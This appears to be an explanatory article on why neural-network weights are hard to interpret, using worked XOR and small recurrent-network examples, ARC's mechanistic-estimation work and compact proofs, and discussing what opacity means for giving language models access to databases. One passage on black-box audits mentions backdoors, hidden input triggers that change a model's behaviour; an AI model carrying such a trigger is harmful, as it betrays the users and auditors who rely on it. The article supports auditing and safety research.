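# Why the learned weights of neural networks are hard to read, and what that means for giving such systems access to outside resources

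## What does a trained network contain, and what would it mean to read it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. A developer starts with random weights and runs an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts them repeatedly until the output is close to what the developer wanted, so no person picks their final values. Neural networks can recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, write text and computer code.

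Training gives the developer a file of weights that works, but usually no explanation of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A mechanism is the computation by which the weights turn an input into an output. A network is opaque when anyone with the file can list its weights but nobody can yet state its mechanisms, and mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to work them out. This matters in practice because companies now connect language models to computer networks, databases and machinery, where an output can change something directly.

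### A network small enough to work by hand

A network that computes exclusive or (XOR) takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A single weighted sum cannot do this. For any formula a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR needs the first pair to add up to 0 and the second to 2. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025), a recap of a standard textbook, describes the usual solution, which is to put a layer of neurons between the inputs and the output.

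A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Two ReLU neurons and one output are enough for XOR:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

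The neurons h₁ and h₂ take the same inputs and together form a layer. The network has nine weights. Four multiply the inputs (all four are 1), two multiply the neurons' outputs (1 and −2), and three are added constants (0, −1 and 0). Specialists call the constants biases, but training sets them in the same way as the other weights.

For the input (1, 1), the first neuron computes 2 and the second computes 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is correct. The values 2 and 1 are activations, which depend on the input, while the nine weights are the same for every input.

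| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Training has to find numbers like these. Suppose eight of the nine are right, but the weight on h₂ in the output is −1 instead of −2. For (1, 1) the network gives 2 − 1 = 1, when the correct answer is 0. Developers often measure error as the squared difference, which here is 1. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the faulty weight as 2 × (output − target) × h₂, which here is 2. A positive slope means that lowering the weight lowers the error, so the procedure lowers the weight by a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, to −1.2. The output for (1, 1) drops to 0.8. Each further round reduces the output by a fifth, and after ten rounds in all it is about 0.11. The other three inputs don't affect this weight, because h₂ is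 0 for all of them, which makes the slope 0.

Real training adjusts all the weights at once. For a language model, the inputs are strings of numbers that stand for words, and the target is the next word in a text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model tries to predict the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

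The nudge depends on how wrong the output was. The developer doesn't specify or check how the network arrived at that output, so more than one method can work. A second network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, also computes XOR without error. It computes the distance between the inputs, whereas the network in the table adds them and lowers its output as the sum rises past 1. Their outputs differ only on inputs outside the four cases. Given (0.5, 0.5), for example, the adding network outputs 1 and the distance network outputs 0.

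A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the adding network, h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are on, so it represents that property by itself. "The inputs differ" is also a feature of this network, but representing it takes both neurons, with their activations combined in the proportion 1 to −2. Researchers call such a fixed proportion a direction across neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The whole adding network is a single circuit, which counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Features are harder to identify in large networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that features are generally neither neurons nor weights, and that researchers must posit them and then look for them, as physicists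 did with subatomic particles.

### The outsider's black box and the insider's

People call neural networks black boxes and mean one of two quite different things by it.

An outsider faces a black box because someone else holds the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients used in training and the ability to train the model further. The paper argues that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a system fully from its outputs alone, so testers rely on guesses about which inputs matter. Such tests have proved unreliable at finding failures outside typical test sets, such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the input changes the system's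 behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model but still recommends it as the minimum, partly because its results are bound to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is true for the inputs the auditor tried. An auditor who sends only 0s and 1s to the two XOR networks will never tell them apart, while someone who can see the nine weights can do so without any queries.

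Access to the weights is enough to explain a network with nine weights, but not a large model. An insider can have every number in a large model and still be unable to explain its result, which is the insider's black box. Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral, is an example. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that its weights have been available for download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 29 October 2026. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts the file at about 610 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per number, and reports that running the model takes four data-centre processors. Anyone with that equipment has white-box access to the model.

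Researchers have unusually complete access to a trained network by the standards of other sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it repeat perfectly, and researchers can intervene at any point with any precision. They compare this to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move single atoms at will, but write that understanding remains elusive. Quanta Magazine compares the weights to a perfect wiring map of a brain and the activations to having an electrode on every neuron, yet these numbers still do not explain the network.

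People with access to a network's weights can examine it more thoroughly than outsiders can. Casper and colleagues list many techniques that require this white-box access, including stronger attacks and further training to search for dormant harmful abilities. But "opaque" here means that the weights are hard to understand even for people who have them, a problem that no disclosure rule can solve.

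### Why length is the smaller problem

Mistral's Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, according to company documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need nine seconds to read the XOR network and about 33,000 years to read Large 4.

Large 4 uses only some of its weights at a time. It contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and each processing step uses four of them plus one that is always active. That is about 52 billion active weights, according to the model card that news.at cites (Exame gives 49 billion, from the documentation of the October preview). Reading just those would take around 1,600 years, and the next piece of text may use different ones.

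These figures only partly explain why a network is hard to read, because conventional programs are long too. An operating system can run to tens of millions of lines, and reading 30 million lines at one a second would take nearly a year. Engineers don't need to read the whole program. To find out what happens when a user deletes a file, an engineer opens the routine for deleting files, follows the few other routines it calls, and ignores the rest. This is possible because the programmers divided the program into parts and named them so that other people could find their way around.

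The labels in a file of weights show which layer each number belongs to and where it enters the arithmetic, but not what it is for. Researchers have tried treating each architectural unit as a part with its own job, but Sharkey and colleagues report that this doesn't work for either neurons or attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model). The source code is readable, but it describes only the multiplying and adding, and it could be the same for a brilliant model and a useless one.

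Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what is missing with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished a computation's goal, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. For the adding network, the goal is to detect a difference, the algorithm is to count and then correct, and the implementation is nine numbers on a chip. For a large model, people know essentially everything about the implementation, but that knowledge does not reveal the algorithm.

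A trained network might be more fairly compared to compiled software than to source code. Compiled software is the machine-readable form in which most programs ship, with the names stripped out, and specialists do manage to reverse-engineer it. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse-engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network as the same three steps: breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Compiled software has parts to find because a programmer wrote them, but the first step is already difficult for a network because nobody knows what the right parts are or whether tidy ones exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field rests on the conjecture that networks that cope well with new inputs do so by algorithms humans can understand. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that if it is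 false, the project of understanding networks is intractable.

Size makes each of these steps slower and more expensive. But it can't be the root cause of the difficulty, because attempts to fully explain some very small networks have also failed.

### Predicting, explaining and guaranteeing

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The definition is sensible, but it combines three achievements that don't always occur together: predicting what a network will do, explaining why it does it, and guaranteeing what it will never do.

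Someone can predict a network's output without knowing its mechanism. The four-line table matches the XOR network's output exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, and a person could compile it without knowing the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model viewed this way to an oracle, which people believe only for outside reasons such as a good track record.

Explaining a network means giving the steps between input and output. The same paper distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate values also match the model's activations layer by layer. "It measures the distance between the inputs" is behaviourally faithful to the adding network on the four cases but wrong about what happens inside. The paper defines faithfulness over a stated distribution of inputs, so a match there does not imply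 a match on other kinds of input.

A guarantee has to cover every input, or every input in a declared range. A little algebra is enough to derive one for the XOR networks. The adding network's output equals the sum of its inputs when that sum is between 0 and 1, 2 minus the sum when the sum is above 1, and 0 when the sum is negative. Its output therefore never exceeds 1, but it has no lower limit, and the input (5, 5) gives −8. The distance network's output never falls below 0 but has no upper limit, so (5, 0) gives 5. If an output above 1 opened a valve, only the adding network would be safe to connect, and no test on the original four inputs could have shown which one was safe.

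A decision about access is mostly of this last kind. Someone who lets a language model run commands on a company database needs to know that it will not delete the customer records, even when given inputs that nobody selected in advance, some of which an attacker may have written. They don't need to know why it words a query one way rather than another. Good average performance is not enough to show that the model is safe. A model that takes ten million actions a day and goes badly wrong once in a million will do so about ten times a day, and a trial of a few thousand cases would almost certainly have found no failures.

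"Never" is too strict for most purposes. Employers hand out passwords without proof of how their staff will behave, and a bank that can reverse mistaken payments can tolerate a few. How firm the assurance must be depends on how much harm an action can do and whether it can be undone. The assurance can also come from outside the weights. A database account with read-only permission prevents deletion whatever the network outputs, provided the permission system itself is sound. Permissions can't give the same assurance when the dangerous action is part of the job. A model that clears out obsolete records must have permission to delete, and which records it deletes depends on the weights.

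## How far can a very small network be read from its weights?

Some trained networks are so small that all their weights fit on one page, and researchers still can't explain them. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of such networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that tries to deduce how networks behave from their weights. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and each was trained on one simple task. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, but despite substantial work they can't yet explain one with 432.

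Both networks read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list (4, 9, 7), the right answer is "third", the position of 7. The networks are recurrent, meaning they take in one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Neurons called hidden neurons carry activations from each step to the next, and these activations are each network's only memory.

The weights form three tables, or matrices. W_hi multiplies the incoming number, W_hh multiplies the activations left over from the previous step, and W_oh turns the final activations into one score for each position in the list. If xₜ is the number at step t, hₜ is the set of activations after that step and n is the length of the list, the whole computation is:

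h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ₋₁ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 1 to n

scores = W_oh hₙ

The network's answer is the position with the highest score. For lists of length n, a network with d hidden neurons has d + d² + nd weights. That is 10 weights for two neurons and lists of two, 32 for four neurons and lists of three, and 432 for sixteen neurons and lists of ten.

### Ten weights

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's researchers worked out a set of ten weights that finds it without error:

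W_hi = (+1, −1)

W_hh = (−1 +1; +1 −1)

W_oh = (+1 −1; −1 +1)

The semicolons separate the rows. If the two neurons are A and B, the matrices amount to these four rules:

new A = ReLU(x − A + B)

new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

score for the first position = A − B

score for the second position = B − A

Given the list (3, 1), the network starts with both neurons at 0. After the 3 arrives, A is 3 and B is ReLU(−3), which is 0. After the 1 arrives, A is ReLU(1 − 3 + 0), which is 0, and B is ReLU(−1 + 3 − 0), which is 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network's output is the second position, which holds the 1. For any list of two numbers, A ends up as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and B as ReLU(x₁ − x₂). These are the same two neurons as in the XOR network that measured distance, except that this network subtracts one from the other instead of adding them.

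Training produced a network that follows the same plan less exactly. It makes about one mistake in 13,000 lists when the numbers come from a standard bell curve centred on zero. ARC's researchers first rescaled its neurons, which changes the weights but not the answers, so that W_hi became exactly (+1, −1). The other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-made version but different sizes:

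new A = ReLU(x − pA + qB)

new B = ReLU(−x + rA − sB)

Here p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are 1 or more. The second position's score minus the first's equals vB − uA, where u and v are positive numbers that come from W_oh. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₁ is larger and negative when x₂ is larger.

Suppose x₁ is positive. After the first step A is x₁ and B is 0, so after the second step A is ReLU(x₂ − px₁) and B is ReLU(rx₁ − x₂). There are three cases:

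- If x₂ is below px₁, only B is above zero. The difference is positive, which is correct because x₁ is larger.
- If x₂ is above rx₁, only A is above zero. The difference is negative, which is correct because x₂ is larger.
- If x₂ is between px₁ and rx₁, both neurons are above zero and the difference is (up + vr)x₁ − (u + v)x₂.

The signs and rough sizes of the weights are enough to settle the first two cases. In the third case the two numbers are fairly close together, and the network always picks correctly only if up + vr equals u + v. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer at a line tilted very slightly from x₁ = x₂ and is wrong for lists that fall between the two lines.

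A slope off by one part in 2,048 tilts the line by 1/4,096 of a radian. Negative values of x₁ give three more cases of the same kind and a second sliver of the same width. Together, the two slivers cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. Lists drawn from the bell curve are spread evenly in every direction around (0, 0), so the share of wrong answers should be 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

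This is about as complete as an explanation of a network can be. It explains why the network answers correctly, identifies the lists it gets wrong (those whose two numbers are almost equal) and predicts how often they will come up. It also led to the perfect hand-made version.

### From ten weights to 432

The argument above splits the inputs into cases. At each step, each neuron is either on (above zero) or off (at zero). For a given pattern of on and off neurons across the steps, the network's output is a sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a constant. Two neurons over two steps could give 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and the 10-weight network uses six of them.

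The maximum number of patterns is 2 raised to the number of neurons times the number of steps. That is 4,096 for four neurons and three steps, and 2¹⁶⁰, or more than a trillion trillion trillion trillion, for sixteen neurons and ten steps. Most of these patterns never occur, but ARC expects the number that do to grow exponentially with depth, which in a recurrent network is the number of steps. Checking every case is therefore hopeless for long lists, even though each case is easy to check.

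The 32-weight network is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries in its weights that let them treat groups of cases together instead of checking every case separately. They made two estimates of its accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computing. They think they more or less fully understand the network, although they are less sure of this than for the 10-weight network. As before, they used what they had learned to build a better network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

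The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time, on a task where guessing would give 10%. Here the researchers stopped listing cases and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. They began with neurons 2 and 4, which take almost nothing from the other fourteen. Their weights are close to these simple rules:

new N2 = N2 + N4

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

The values of these two neurons, N2 and N4, always add up to the largest number so far. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, then N2 goes 0, 3, 3 and N4 goes 3, 0, 2, so their sum goes 3, 3, 5. N4 alone is the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum.

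Three more neurons build on this pair:

| Neuron | What it computes, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number so far, leaving out the latest |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that |
| 7 | How far the latest number falls below the largest so far |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number one place before the latest |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two places before the latest |

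Each maximum also includes zero, so it is never negative. Neurons 6 and 1 are useful because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC's researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and hand-built a network that is right 99% of the time.

That hand-made network doesn't explain the trained one. It has 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has 16, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to anything in their design. Most of the 11 undecoded neurons connect to many others, so nobody can study them in small groups. The descriptions in the table are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that build on other neurons. The researchers know roughly what five neurons do, but that isn't enough to explain the 95.3% figure.

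Two readers worked on the problem in replies to ARC's post. One found a formula that closely fits the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. They had only partly worked out how the weights produce that behaviour, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position. The other reader showed that the on-off pattern is fairly stable once a large number has arrived, so much of the computation reduces to matrix multiplication. Both replies make progress, but neither includes an estimate of the accuracy that competes with running the network.

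### Two tests of an explanation

An explanation can sound convincing and still leave out most of what a network does, so ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the network's performance that someone deduces from its weights without running it on samples. The prediction of one error in 13,000 is one example. A guess of 10% for the 432-weight network, from someone who knows only that it chooses between ten positions, also counts, so ARC needs a way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

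One test compares the error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computing. To sample, a researcher runs the network on random lists and counts the right answers. Ten thousand lists would typically give the 432-weight network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and would take roughly 30 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. The mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

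The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the conjecture behind this test, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself, that would let a mechanistic method do as well as sampling. The post says that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but gives an example of how such a method differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes strings of n binary digits, and a researcher has seen it output 1 on a hundred of them. Someone who samples concludes that the average output is about 1. A mechanistic method that starts from a guess of 0 and has found no structure can count only the hundred outputs it has computed, so its estimate is 100 divided by 2ⁿ. To give a higher estimate, it needs a reason, based on the weights, to expect that other inputs also give 1.

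The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's success still looks like coincidence after the explanation. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates it with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. With no explanation, getting TRUE on all 256 possible inputs is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit for the explanation, but an OR gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. A closer look at the gates shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE. Checking that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23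 bits.

An explanation is complete, on this account, when the total is no larger than the amount of selection that went into making the network. If training in effect picked one set of weights out of 2⁴⁰, then 40 bits of surprise is what anyone should expect. ARC's count for the 10-weight network comes to about 40:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four in W_hh
- 4 bits for which input counts for more in each of the four safe cases
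- 22 bits for the two close matches of one part in 2,048, at 11 bits each

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, and so considers it a full understanding. The same method would fail on a much deeper network because every case makes the explanation longer. If each of the 432 weights takes up 32 bits, together they take up 13,824 bits, and a list of cases longer than that explains less than the weights do.

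The bit counts are partly subjective. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate, and someone who allowed for more kinds of gate would count more bits. Comparing an explanation with sampling avoids this problem, and ARC now mostly uses that comparison. The explanation of the 10-weight network easily beats sampling, because a few operations gave a figure that would otherwise have taken tens of thousands of samples. The explanation of the 32-weight network roughly ties with sampling. Nobody has a method that matches sampling on the 432-weight network. ARC has posed this as an open challenge and says that success would be a major research breakthrough.

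### Better understanding, shorter proofs

An earlier experiment tested explanations by a stricter standard, mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 weights, many more than the AlgZoo network that nobody can explain, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

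The main mechanism in these networks is simple. Each has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest number usually contributes most to the result. The network then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers ablated, or set to zero, the part of the attention computation that depends on position, the average accuracy was 99.93%.

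The team then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy from its weights. At one extreme, a computer can run the network on all 16.8 million possible lists, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. The other strategies use more and more of the explanation to reduce the amount of computation. One strategy checks lists containing at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and deduces a bound for all the rest.

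| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check lists of up to three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism to skip most of those | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Also replace two matrices with simpler approximations | 61.0% | about 2 million |

Knowing the mechanism cut the work by a factor of about four million, and the proof still guaranteed more than 95% accuracy. In *Compact Proofs*, shorter proofs needed more understanding, and explanations closer to what the network does gave tighter guarantees. This offers a way to score an explanation without relying on whether it sounds right.

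The last two rows of the table show the weakness of the approach. The networks are still right 99.92% of the time, but the shortest proofs guarantee far less. The team traces this to small irregularities in the weights, with no pattern anyone can find. In practice these mostly cancel out or make no difference, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. When there are several parts to combine, the worst case soon becomes so bad that the guarantee is worthless. With cruder bounds on the irregularities, some strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

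Gross and various co-authors have since applied the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling four or five objects. Earlier researchers had published conflicting explanations of these networks. The paper's explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones, which is good evidence that it is closer to the truth. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a layer that earlier work on modular-addition networks had left unexplained.

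ARC supported the *Compact Proofs* work but concluded that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. It proposes instead to assume that irregularities are random until someone finds a pattern in them, just as most people would estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this approach to the same kind of network that Gross and colleagues studied, and according to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But these estimates are not guarantees, and they can be badly wrong if the irregularities contain a pattern that nobody has noticed, such as a hidden fault.

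### Whether anyone needs to understand this much

A practical engineer could object that all these tests ask for too much. Sampling can measure the 432-weight network's accuracy almost at once, without a theory. Partial understanding can also be useful. Decoding five neurons was enough to find a design that works better than the trained network. An engineer who wants to fix one kind of mistake may need to understand only one circuit. ARC itself accepts that partial success could bring practical benefits.

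The objection is right about average accuracy, but it is much weaker for the rare failures that matter when a model can act on a database, because sampling seldom finds them. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total.

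The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has shown that the idea can work, but only on untrained networks, whose weights are still at their random starting values. In its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the best methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. In some cases they also estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error under 30%. The methods do worse on deeper networks, and they depend on the weights being random, which is no longer true after training. AIcrowd, which runs a 2026 contest with ARC to improve the methods, describes doing the same for trained networks as "remarkably hard". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet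 fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding the structure in a network and using it, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Even if this research succeeds, ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Another program would use the explanation to calculate the risk of a failure, and people would have to trust that program's answer.

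It is also uncertain how much the 432-weight network reveals about large ones. ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to understand these networks first. That is a good reason not to expect complete explanations of large models soon. But difficulty doesn't always rise with the number of weights, since the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers are about 19 times bigger and their main mechanism is clear. The 432-weight network may be hard to understand partly because it has only 16 neurons, while the tidy solution that ARC built by hand needed 22.

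## Why do weight matrices not divide into natural parts?

To reverse-engineer a network, a researcher first has to divide it into parts. The weights are already divided into matrices, rows, columns and entries, but the developer chose these divisions before training, and nothing in training makes the network's mechanisms match them.

### One function, many sets of weights

The adding XOR network has a neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and an output y = h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose someone doubles every weight going into h₂ and halves the weight coming out of it:

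h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

y = h₁ − h₂

For the input (1, 1), h₂ is now 2 instead of 1, and the output is still 2 − 2 = 0. Doubling what goes into a ReLU always doubles what comes out, so the two versions agree on every input. Any other positive factor would work too. The −2 in the original network could have been −1 or −50, so its size can't be interpreted without the weights going into h₂.

The order of the neurons is arbitrary as well. Swapping h₁ and h₂, along with their weights, changes the weight file but not the function the network computes. The 16 hidden neurons in ARC's 432-weight network can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

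These two kinds of freedom are mostly a nuisance. Researchers can settle the scale by convention, as ARC did when it rescaled the 10-weight network to make W_hi exactly (+1, −1), and the neurons are still the same neurons afterwards. Attention heads are harder to pin down. For each word, a head multiplies the word's activations by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query, and by another, W_K, to get a key. To score how much one word should draw on another, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Here are two versions of a tiny head, applied to a word with activations (0, 1) and another with activations (1, 1):

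| | W_Q | W_K | Query | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | (1 0; 0 1) | (2 1; 1 2) | (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Version 2 | (1 1; 0 1) | (2 1; −1 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |

The scores match for every pair of words because the two matrices affect the score only through their product, W_QᵀW_K (ᵀ swaps rows and columns). In both versions that product is (2 1; 1 2). The bottom-left entry of W_K is 1 in one version and −1 in the other, so here even the sign of a weight has no meaning by itself. Many recent language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the word's position, which removes most, but not all, of the freedom to change the matrices without changing the scores.

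### One matrix, many sums

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in attention heads by studying the product of the two matrices instead of each matrix separately. They then have to divide the product into parts, which is the same problem they face with any other weight matrix.

The simplest possible part is a rank-one matrix. It measures one property of the input and adds some amount of one fixed pattern to the output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe such a piece as reading one direction and writing another. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but the sum is not unique. The matrix (2 1; 1 2) turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), and here are two ways to split it:

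By input: (2 1; 1 2) = (2 0; 1 0) + (0 1; 0 2)

By sum and difference: (2 1; 1 2) = (1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5) + (0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5)

The split by input has one piece that depends only on x₁ and another that depends only on x₂. The other split has one piece that depends only on x₁ + x₂ and another that depends only on x₁ − x₂. A researcher using the first split would report that the matrix handles its two inputs separately, while one using the second would report that it works with their sum and difference. Both reports would be right about the arithmetic, and there are infinitely many other splits, because any two nonparallel input directions give one.

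Mathematicians have a standard way to choose a split, the singular value decomposition, which requires the directions to be at right angles. For this matrix, it gives the split by sum and difference. But training doesn't force a network's features to be at right angles, and they can't all be if the network stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. The decomposition also yields no more pieces than the matrix has rows. Cao and colleagues split one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, into 36,864 pieces, nine times its number of rows.

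The inputs can help to choose a split. If the matrix only ever receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input uses one piece of the split by input but both pieces of the split by sum and difference. If it only ever receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), the reverse is true. As Cao and colleagues put it, the weights alone do not specify which pieces correspond to mechanisms that the model uses, and its activations narrow the choice. Several current tools rely on this idea. They also assume that a mechanism should need only a few pieces at a time, which is a reasonable preference, but no one can derive it from the matrix.

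### Computations that cross the boundaries

A single computation can be spread over several parts of a network. Two neurons are enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose a network has two neurons that receive a number x. The first gives x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second gives −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the output y is the first minus the second. If x is 3, the neurons give 3 and 0, so y is 3. If x is −3, they give 0 and 3, so y is −3. Together they pass x along unchanged, but someone who examined only the first would conclude that the network throws negative numbers away. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same difficulty in language models, where representations can be spread across attention heads and even across layers.

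The same two neurons show why nobody can read weights without knowing the data. If x is never negative in practice, the second neuron always outputs 0, and the weight on its output could be −1 or a million without affecting anything. Someone with only the file of weights can't tell whether x is ever negative, so they can't tell whether that weight matters.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a less obvious case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin, the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This drop does not show that the selected neurons hold knowledge about capitals, because replacing their activations with their values from other questions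 barely changed the margin. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the rest of the network was relying on something close to a constant. Finding this out required running the model on several questions and comparing the activations.

Another experiment built on a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose researchers removed 18 neurons from a larger model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 2 billion weights on questions that took two steps of reasoning, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and set their activations to what they had been when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model favour the first-step answer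 over the final one, such as "France" over "Paris".

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer, so an experimenter who found one could easily mistake it for the only place where the step happens. Such separate subsets were less common when the model was confident (4 of 13 cases, against 13 of 15 when it was less sure), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Activations copied from an unrelated question also reduced the margin considerably, so part of the effect is plain disruption, and the neurons may not encode "France" specifically.

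### Facts with no short description

Even if a large network were divided into the right parts, an explanation of it might be too long for anyone to take in. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this is likely. They point out that under 100 lines of code can define an image-recognition network and its training, while the trained network has millions of weights. In their view, people can meaningfully understand something only if it has a compact description.

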